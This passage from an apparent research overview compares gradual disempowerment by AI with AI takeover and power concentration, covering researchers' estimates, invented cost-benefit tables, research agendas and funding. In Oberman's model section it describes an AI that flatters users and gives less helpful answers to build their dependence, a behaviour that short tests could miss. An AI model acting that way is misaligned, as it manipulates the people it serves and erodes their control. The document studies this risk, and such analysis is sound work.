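His guess covers only a narrow version, in which researchers have solved alignment but everyone still loses control, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. He finds it much more convincing that a few owners of capital would keep their influence, which he counts as power concentration. He accepts that this could happen through ordinary competition, without anyone plotting a coup. He calls his notes "very rough" and says he spent a couple of days on them.

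Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Davidson had set the bar too high, since a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, not as plausible as an AI takeover. Davidson agreed that this was fair and edited his essay to qualify the claim. In the same discussion, he distinguished absolute disempowerment, in which people might die, from relative disempowerment, in which the future is merely much worse than it could have been. He thought AI advisers would probably warn people who were about to die, but found it more plausible that they would fail to warn of the relative kind. The tenfold gap is therefore less convincing for relative disempowerment.

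Greenblatt also gives priority to misalignment, which he considers fairly likely to disempower all humans. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he doubts that job loss would lead to huge numbers of deaths, though he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of the power.

The blogger thezvi holds nearly the opposite view. Even if researchers solve alignment, he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome unless something more dramatic goes wrong first. He and Davidson could agree on the chance of a sudden takeover and still disagree completely about what would happen in the decades after people avoided one.

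None of these estimates comes from data, because no society has been through anything similar. Davidson's "ten times" is one researcher's judgement, and another careful reader could easily say two or a hundred.

Davidson also argues that people have to work on preventing takeovers and coups in advance, because by the time one becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop. He expects a gradual problem to be easier to fix as it develops, so he suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until it is under way. This is sensible if the process takes decades and people keep enough influence to respond, but riskier if AI progress keeps accelerating, as METR found at Anthropic, because years of preparation might have to fit into months.

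### Who else will work on it?

A problem can deserve more attention than a likelier one if hardly anyone is working on it. 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. It ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first and calls power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems. It is much less sure about the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which it considers potentially very important. It thinks some people should probably focus on that problem, but doesn't know how likely it is or what would help most. It adds that advanced AI might solve the problem for us, that there may be no good solution, and that a world run by AI might turn out to be good.

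A researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit where Davidson also works, gave three similar reasons for prioritizing other problems. People would probably see the worst scenarios coming and prevent them, particularly with AI's help. The more likely scenarios might be strange but not especially bad. Where the outcome would be bad, changing the course of history seems unusually hard. The researcher stressed that opinions at Forethought varied and thought that Davidson and another colleague were "pretty worried" about such scenarios.

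A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that many people evidently don't see the problem coming. AI safety researchers, for example, had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. Seeing it coming wouldn't be enough, because each company or country can have good reasons to carry on whatever the others do. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that others will address a problem if it is real, since nobody would start if everyone assumed this. He partly agreed with the third point. Nobody knows how to solve the problem yet, but he thought it was important enough to justify the long effort of finding out.

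His reply about neglect is stronger than his reply about tractability. Readers can check how few people work on gradual disempowerment, but he can still only hope that more research would make it solvable.

Power concentration has few researchers too. The blog post *Extreme power concentration* says "far too few people" work on it and names three organisations, including the author's own. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, published by Forethought, ranks preventing dictatorship first among problems other than AI takeover and engineered pandemics. One of its reasons is that human labour would soon become worthless after AGI. Kulveit and colleagues start from nearly the same premise but worry that everyone will lose control, whereas Forethought is more concerned about one person taking power.

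### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can combine likelihood, severity and neglect:

harm avoided = probability × severity × share of the risk that one more researcher removes

All the inputs below are invented. Extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000 points. The first researchers on a problem usually find the easiest improvements, so one more person removes a share of the problem equal to 5% divided by the number already working on it.

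| Scenario | Probability | Severity | Researchers now | Share removed by one more | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI | 10% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 5 |
| Extreme power concentration | 10% | 500,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Everyone loses control despite aligned AI | 1% | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 10 |

Gradual disempowerment, in the last row, is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But it has only a twentieth as many researchers, so one more person saves twice as many points. This advantage shrinks as people join. With 100 researchers on gradual disempowerment, the next one would save 5 points, about the same as in misalignment research. On these numbers, only about 50 people should switch from misalignment to gradual disempowerment.

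The case for prioritizing gradual disempowerment is weaker when the alternative is power concentration, which in the table is just as neglected and ten times as likely. Someone who accepted Davidson's guess and wanted to work on a neglected problem would therefore choose power concentration, even though it is rated only half as bad as extinction.

The result for gradual disempowerment also changes a great deal with each input.

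| What changes | Points saved by one more researcher |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The outcome is only half as bad | 5 |
| Progress is four times as hard | 2.5 |
| 1,000 researchers will be working on it before the important decisions | 0.5 |
| The probability is 50%, closer to thezvi's view | 500 |

The first two changes reflect the Forethought researcher's doubts, and the third reflects Davidson's expectation that people can respond later. If many more researchers will start working on the problem in time, the small number working on it today hardly matters. The disagreement about probability matters most.

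Price's rule about disasters is a reason not to ignore any of the three scenarios, but it can't rank them, because all three would be disastrous. Price also discusses the objection that anyone could win this kind of argument by claiming enormous stakes, however tiny the probability. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The 1% in the table is also far from tiny, but it is only a guess, and 0.01% would be about as easy to defend.

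Job losses that are already happening would score low. If they were a thousandth as bad as extinction and 500 researchers were studying them, one more researcher would save 0.1 points. People who put today's workers first can accept these numbers and still argue that we owe something to people who are suffering now, and that the existence of a larger danger doesn't reduce what we owe them.

### Where the calculation breaks down

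The scenarios overlap, although the table treats them as separate. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes misuse, misalignment and power concentration as families of scenarios that don't exclude one another. The probability of each scenario therefore depends partly on how we classify outcomes. Suppose there is an 8% chance that most people lose their influence because nobody needs their work, and that in seven out of eight such cases a small elite stays in charge. Davidson would count 7% as power concentration and 1% as gradual disempowerment. Someone who classified outcomes by cause would count all 8% as gradual disempowerment. Their estimates for gradual disempowerment would differ by a factor of eight, even though they expected the same things to happen.

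One scenario can also make another more dangerous. A reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that even badly misaligned AI might not cause a catastrophe while the economy still needs people. Another participant compared such AI to terrible governments, which have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful AI turns out to be misaligned. If the economy still needs people, this leads to catastrophe 10% of the time, and if it doesn't, 70% of the time. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall risk is 8%:

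20% × (50% × 10% + 50% × 70%) = 8%

Now suppose that, because of research on gradual disempowerment, the chance that the economy no longer needs people is 40% instead of 50%. The risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI then falls by 1.2 percentage points, to 6.8%. The table leaves out this reduction, even though it is larger than the entire 1% risk listed for gradual disempowerment. The benefit would be much smaller in a scenario like AI 2027, where most people still have jobs when the AI gains the upper hand.

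Work on preventing a takeover and work on gradual disempowerment are each worth little if the other fails completely. If thezvi is right, preventing a takeover might only delay the loss of control. Suppose nine in ten of the futures without a takeover ended in an equally bad gradual disempowerment. Preventing a takeover would then help only one time in ten, and the 5 points in the first table would shrink to 0.5. But if a takeover came first, all the work on gradual disempowerment would have been useless.

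Some policies reduce one risk and increase another. The Forethought researcher thought belief in gradual disempowerment strengthened the case for a single international project to build AGI, because such a project would remove much of the competition that pushes people aside. But it would also put the most powerful AI under one management. If the project halved the risk of gradual disempowerment from 1% to 0.5%, the benefit would be 5,000 points on the table's scale. If it also raised the risk of extreme power concentration from 10% to 12%, the harm would be 10,000 points. Researchers who studied only one of the two risks could easily recommend the wrong policy.

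Finally, the calculation assumes that any researcher could work equally well on any of these problems. A political scientist who knows how to measure voters' influence may be of little use in testing AI for hidden aims. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with backgrounds in history, economics, sociology and political science may be especially useful for studying gradual disempowerment. Many of them would never have become alignment researchers, so hiring them would take few people away from work on misalignment, though it could still take money from that work.

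## How have these frameworks guided research?

Several years before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment, researchers began breaking the loss of human influence into questions small enough for political scientists to answer.

### The agendas that came first

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) starts from a scenario in which a leading AI company realises that a big push over the next 6 to 24 months could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations and military strategy. In this scenario, nobody knows which abilities would come first or how to use them safely. Dafoe sorts the research that would prepare people for this into three areas: what AI could do, how companies, governments and citizens would compete over it, and what institutions people would ideally create to manage it.

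This agenda already contains many of the ideas in the later frameworks. Dafoe expected the labour share to keep shrinking once AI reached human level. He warned that autonomous weapons could let a dictator use force without the consent of soldiers, and that countries might compete for investors by neglecting everyone else. He also listed "value erosion from competition" as one of four catastrophic risks, in which people repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what keeps them competitive, as the owner of the hammer factory did.

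To make the future of democracy easier to study, Dafoe named six factors that help shape a government: the distribution of wealth, and technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. AI could help citizens act together. For example, a voter could promise to support a third party if 40% of other voters did the same, and software could find out whether enough of them would. But Dafoe thought good personal advisers might need AI close to AGI. If so, AI representatives could arrive too late for Greenblatt's plan.

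Dafoe also thought these questions would be less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years (by 2028), so a researcher who expected fast progress and followed this advice would have worked on something else.

Critch and Krueger took a more technical approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They described 29 research directions, each with a scenario showing why it might matter and a warning about how it could backfire. They grouped the directions by the number of people and AI systems involved, because some problems arise only when there is more than one person or system. For example, two rival laboratories that distrust each other might agree that each can shut down the other's system, but someone would have to design systems that allow this.

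One of Critch and Krueger's scenarios is economic displacement, in which self-sufficient automated companies leave people with no bargaining power, as in Critch's later production web scenario. This led them to look for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with AI.

They illustrate the problem with the example of Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. She pays a marketing firm to improve the layout. When her competitors still rank higher in Google's results, she lets the firm choose her headlines too, and eventually it writes every post. Each step makes sense for her business, but by the end she has no part in the blog.

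Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy. Critch and Krueger use a related idea called a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program to play the game and wouldn't want to replace it after seeing the other's. To apply this to people, a researcher would write a program that imitates how a person makes decisions. If that program is in equilibrium with an AI system and predicts the real person's behaviour very well, the person's role should be fairly secure.

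There is one trivial solution, a game that rewards only humans. The jobs that Korinek and Suh imagine society reserving for people, such as priest or judge, work in much the same way. Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether there are any other solutions. They saw three reasons why there might not be: people are slower than software, they may make worse decisions, and others may trust them less because their minds can't be inspected. They also warned that the same mathematics could help someone build AI systems that cooperate well with one another but badly with people.

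### From a warning to a list of projects

After *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, many readers asked what could be done about the problem it describes. Raymond Douglas, one of its lead authors, answered later that year with a list of research projects. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He also offered comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and had received seven plans at his last update.

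Several projects test the gradual disempowerment argument. Researchers usually explain it by holding every other AI problem fixed, and Douglas wanted someone to work out what happens if misaligned AI, attempted coups and self-improving AI arrive at the same time. He also wanted models in which property rights can weaken. Economists often assume these rights will hold, as in the wage models.

Another project was to study historical parallels. Two political researchers debated one at a workshop that David Duvenaud and colleagues held on 14 July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe on cases in which technological competition pushed states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that if only two states are competing,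 there can be a stable outcome in which both keep looking after their people. That would be encouraging if the United States and China remain the only serious competitors in AI, but less so if more countries catch up. Douglas's list probably didn't prompt either researcher's work, since it came out so soon before the workshop.

Douglas most wanted to work on indicators himself. He expects regulation to fail in the long run but considers it crucial in the short run, and regulators can't write good rules without something to measure. He later co-wrote *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude.

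He also proposed simulating societies of hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether the agents can escape bad situations together. At the workshop, Tianyi Qiu presented a study of a related problem, in which AI influences what people write and their writing then influences AI, until a belief or custom becomes hard to change. The experiment with personal agents in *Worse Together* is also relevant, though its teams had at most sixteen agents.

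The most ambitious project is a mathematical theory of how to align a whole civilisation. Giving individuals more power is not enough, because institutions shape what individuals want, and people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. A healthy democracy therefore needs good institutions and citizens who want to keep them. Douglas wants a theory that could explain, for example, why the American constitution hasn't led to one person holding all the power. He suspects people will need AI's help to find it.

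No one at the workshop covered in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* had a solution. The organiser describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the event would make people notice the lack of a plan, but worried that it would instead suggest that experts had the problem under control.

The organisers scheduled a second workshop, on culture, economics and governance, for 3 December 2025 in San Diego. They announced speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and listed the economist Anton Korinek as a tentative speaker. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, was a separate event with different organisers. It focused on what would be left for scientists to do once machines could produce knowledge.

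### Modelling the loss of control

An AI that can only give advice may still be unsafe, even though people can always ignore it. For example, someone who asks for driving directions every day may stop checking them, and after a year may be unable to find the way alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this risk mathematically and presents the model as a formal version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

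The model tracks reliance, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice:

reliance next round = reliance now × (1 − decay) + boost × (1 − reliance now)

The boost depends on what the AI tells the person. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer, which gives no boost, or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence, perhaps by flattering the person. The AI tries to maximise the person's approval. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but a person who relies on the AI more will rate all its later answers more highly.

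In Oberman's example, reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade. An answer that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 points but raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. The AI values approval 5% less for each round it has to wait. If its memory is wiped after 15 rounds, building dependence in the first round gains about 0.097 points over the other 14, which is less than the 0.1 points lost. With 16 rounds, the gain is about 0.102 points, and the AI starts building dependence.

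If nobody ever wipes the memory, the AI keeps building dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47% of its advice. If the AI discounts the future by only 1% a round, it continues until the person follows about 90%. The AI has the same goal in every case and behaves differently only because the relationship lasts longer or it is more patient, so a test in short conversations could miss the problem.

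Oberman compares three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Does it limit how much control the person can lose from now on? | Does it remove the AI's reason to build dependence? | Does it undo harm from earlier advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the AI's influence once, at launch | No | No | No |
| A fixed limit on reliance | Yes | Not usually | No |
| Wiping the AI's memory regularly | Not in general | Yes, if the sessions are short enough | No |

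The limit and the memory wipe both make the AI less useful, because good advice also works better when people follow it and the AI remembers them.

The model assumes that reliance raises approval. *Who's in Charge?* offers some support for this, because users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them. But the model leaves out changes in what people want, the gradual loss of their skills, and people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also covers only one person with one adviser. Oberman points out that a limit for a whole society would have to come from people who use AI themselves and might be persuaded to relax it.

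Ze Shen Chin and three co-authors start from a more basic question, which is what "control" means. Most earlier writers had in mind control over AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, control is the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. This has four requirements, which the insurer with 100 remaining employees can illustrate:

- Its managers must be able to set goals and change them.
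- They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. If nobody reads the files, they can't observe.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. A hundred people can't recheck 8,000 decisions a day.
- The parts of the company must pursue compatible goals. A claims system that saves money by delaying valid claims may undermine the sales team's promise of quick payment.

Under this definition, people can lose control of something they care about without AI gaining control of it, as would happen if AI accidentally disrupted the food supply. Control also depends on whose goals we consider and how important those goals are. This makes relative disempowerment easier to describe. For example, a former claims handler who lives on a state payment may have full control over how to spend the day but none over tax policy.

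However, the definition is so broad that under it people lose control all the time, and Chin and colleagues accept that this was true long before advanced AI. It is a good checklist for finding what has failed in a particular institution, but a government can't use it to decide how much loss of control is too much.

### Would AI that complements workers delay full automation?

Douglas's list also included AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed this idea into a proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They argue that AI developers build whatever tests reward, and that most tests reward AI that works alone and outperforms people. They want more tests of how well a person and an AI perform together, including whether the person learns anything and knows when to distrust the AI.

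The two kinds of test can favour different systems. In one cited study, making an AI more accurate sometimes made the team worse, because people found it harder to predict the AI's mistakes. In another, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave feedback on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the text for them, because they stayed too close to its version.

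Testing teams of people and AI is slow and expensive because it requires recruiting participants and getting ethical approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap automated tests for every model, simulated users for the next stage, and real people only when a system is nearly ready for use. They admit that simulated users probably don't get tired or make the full range of human mistakes. They also point to Anthropic's augmentation figure, which rose from 47% to 52% but doesn't show whether people do better work with Claude.

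Greenblatt doubts that any of this would delay full automation by much. The best way to make AI more helpful to people is usually to make it more capable in general, which also makes it better at working alone. Useful assistants would also attract more investment in AI. At best, he expects full automation to come slightly later, or people to get more help before it comes. Another reader of Douglas's list added that most of the profit comes from removing people completely. A lorry that drives itself for 90% of the journey still needs a driver on board, so the owner saves little until the last 10% is automated.

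Douglas agrees that full automation will probably come eventually. But developers may be aiming for general-purpose agents because they are an obvious target, and he thinks better alternatives could draw away some of that effort. Supporters of the idea also value the period in which a person with AI still does better than AI alone, because people could use that time to improve their institutions. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs gain little from human help.

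Suppose good tools for human–AI teams would arrive in year 3, and AI would overtake those teams in year 5. If research on complementary AI brings the tools forward to year 2, people get three useful years instead of two, even though full automation comes no later. But if the extra investment also brings full automation forward to year 4, they gain nothing. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong against the hope of delaying full automation for long, but weaker against the hope of a better transition, as long as the research doesn't speed up AI in general.

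### What economists and safety researchers now want to study

Economists have raised some of the same questions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Most are familiar economic subjects such as growth, innovation and income distribution, but the list also includes decision-making power, safety risks and human wellbeing. *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published a version in November 2026.

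This agenda predates *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a 2024 draft, which followed a workshop that March, Agrawal and colleagues were already asking how AI might shift political power and what economists could do to align AI with what society wants. They also listed indicators to watch, from computing power and energy use to wages, share prices and the labour share, but none of these measures political influence. They edited the book that followed, which contains sixteen studies, including Restrepo's chapter on wages after AGI.

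The clearest sign of recognition among AI safety researchers is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies and several government institutes. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe research on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized". They count both people passively surrendering control and AI actively resisting people as forms of losing control. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, they recommend studying gradual disempowerment and discussing how people can keep meaningful control over institutions.

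But the recommendation takes up only one short paragraph. In the report's summary for policymakers, the priorities for loss of control are mostly about testing AI systems and supervising them inside AI companies. The summary's section on AI agents in the economy treats unreliable agents as an obstacle to wider adoption and doesn't mention what adoption might do to workers. The report also covers only technical research, which leaves out most of what a political scientist or historian could contribute.

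### Who pays for this research?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded some of this research for years. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe thanks it among other funders, including the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Oberman thanks it and Canada's research council for science and engineering for supporting the 2026 model of AI advice. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported Duvenaud's first workshop, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab supported the economists' draft. None of these acknowledgements gives an amount.

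Few organisations specialise in studying gradual disempowerment. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) names four that are working on it "or at least noting" it. Two, the AI Objectives Institute and Kulveit's research group in Prague, are connected to the original paper. Collins lists the other two, including the Center for AI Safety, because they warn that people could become too dependent on AI.

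The largest published sum is the $350 million Anthropic committed to economic research and fellowships. That money is for studying AI's economic effects in general, but even 1% would pay 20 researchers $175,000 each for a year, which could matter a great deal in such a small field. Anthropic also has data that outsiders can't get. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, relied on the company for access to users' conversations. Sharing this data makes the research possible, but it also lets a company that sells automation influence which of automation's effects people can study.

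### New research or new labels?

Kulveit and colleagues made the original argument about gradual disempowerment in January 2025, and Douglas then called for ways to measure the loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?*, which Douglas co-wrote, defined signs of disempowerment that a classifier could look for in a transcript and reported the results in January 2026. That July, the Singapore report recommended more research on gradual disempowerment.

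Recommendations to researchers don't oblige any company or government to act. Measures of job loss have come closer to affecting decisions, as in Anthropic's plan for responding to rising unemployment.

Much of the research would probably have happened without these frameworks. Dafoe and the economists were studying inequality and political power before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, and some of the work on Collins's reading list is decades older. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work leaves operators with less practice for the emergencies they still have to handle. A 1999 experiment found that people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. Describing this older work as research on disempowerment gives it a new audience without changing its findings. The proposal to test human–AI teams also closely resembles one in a 2025 paper by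 Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who wanted such tests mainly to keep human labour economically relevant.

The frameworks have had a clearer effect on research that tries to test or formalise their claims. *Who's in Charge?* and Oberman's model are the best examples. Both concern individuals, who are much easier to observe or model than institutions. The frameworks' central claim is about governments and companies, and it has so far led to more essays, talks and historical comparisons than measurements.
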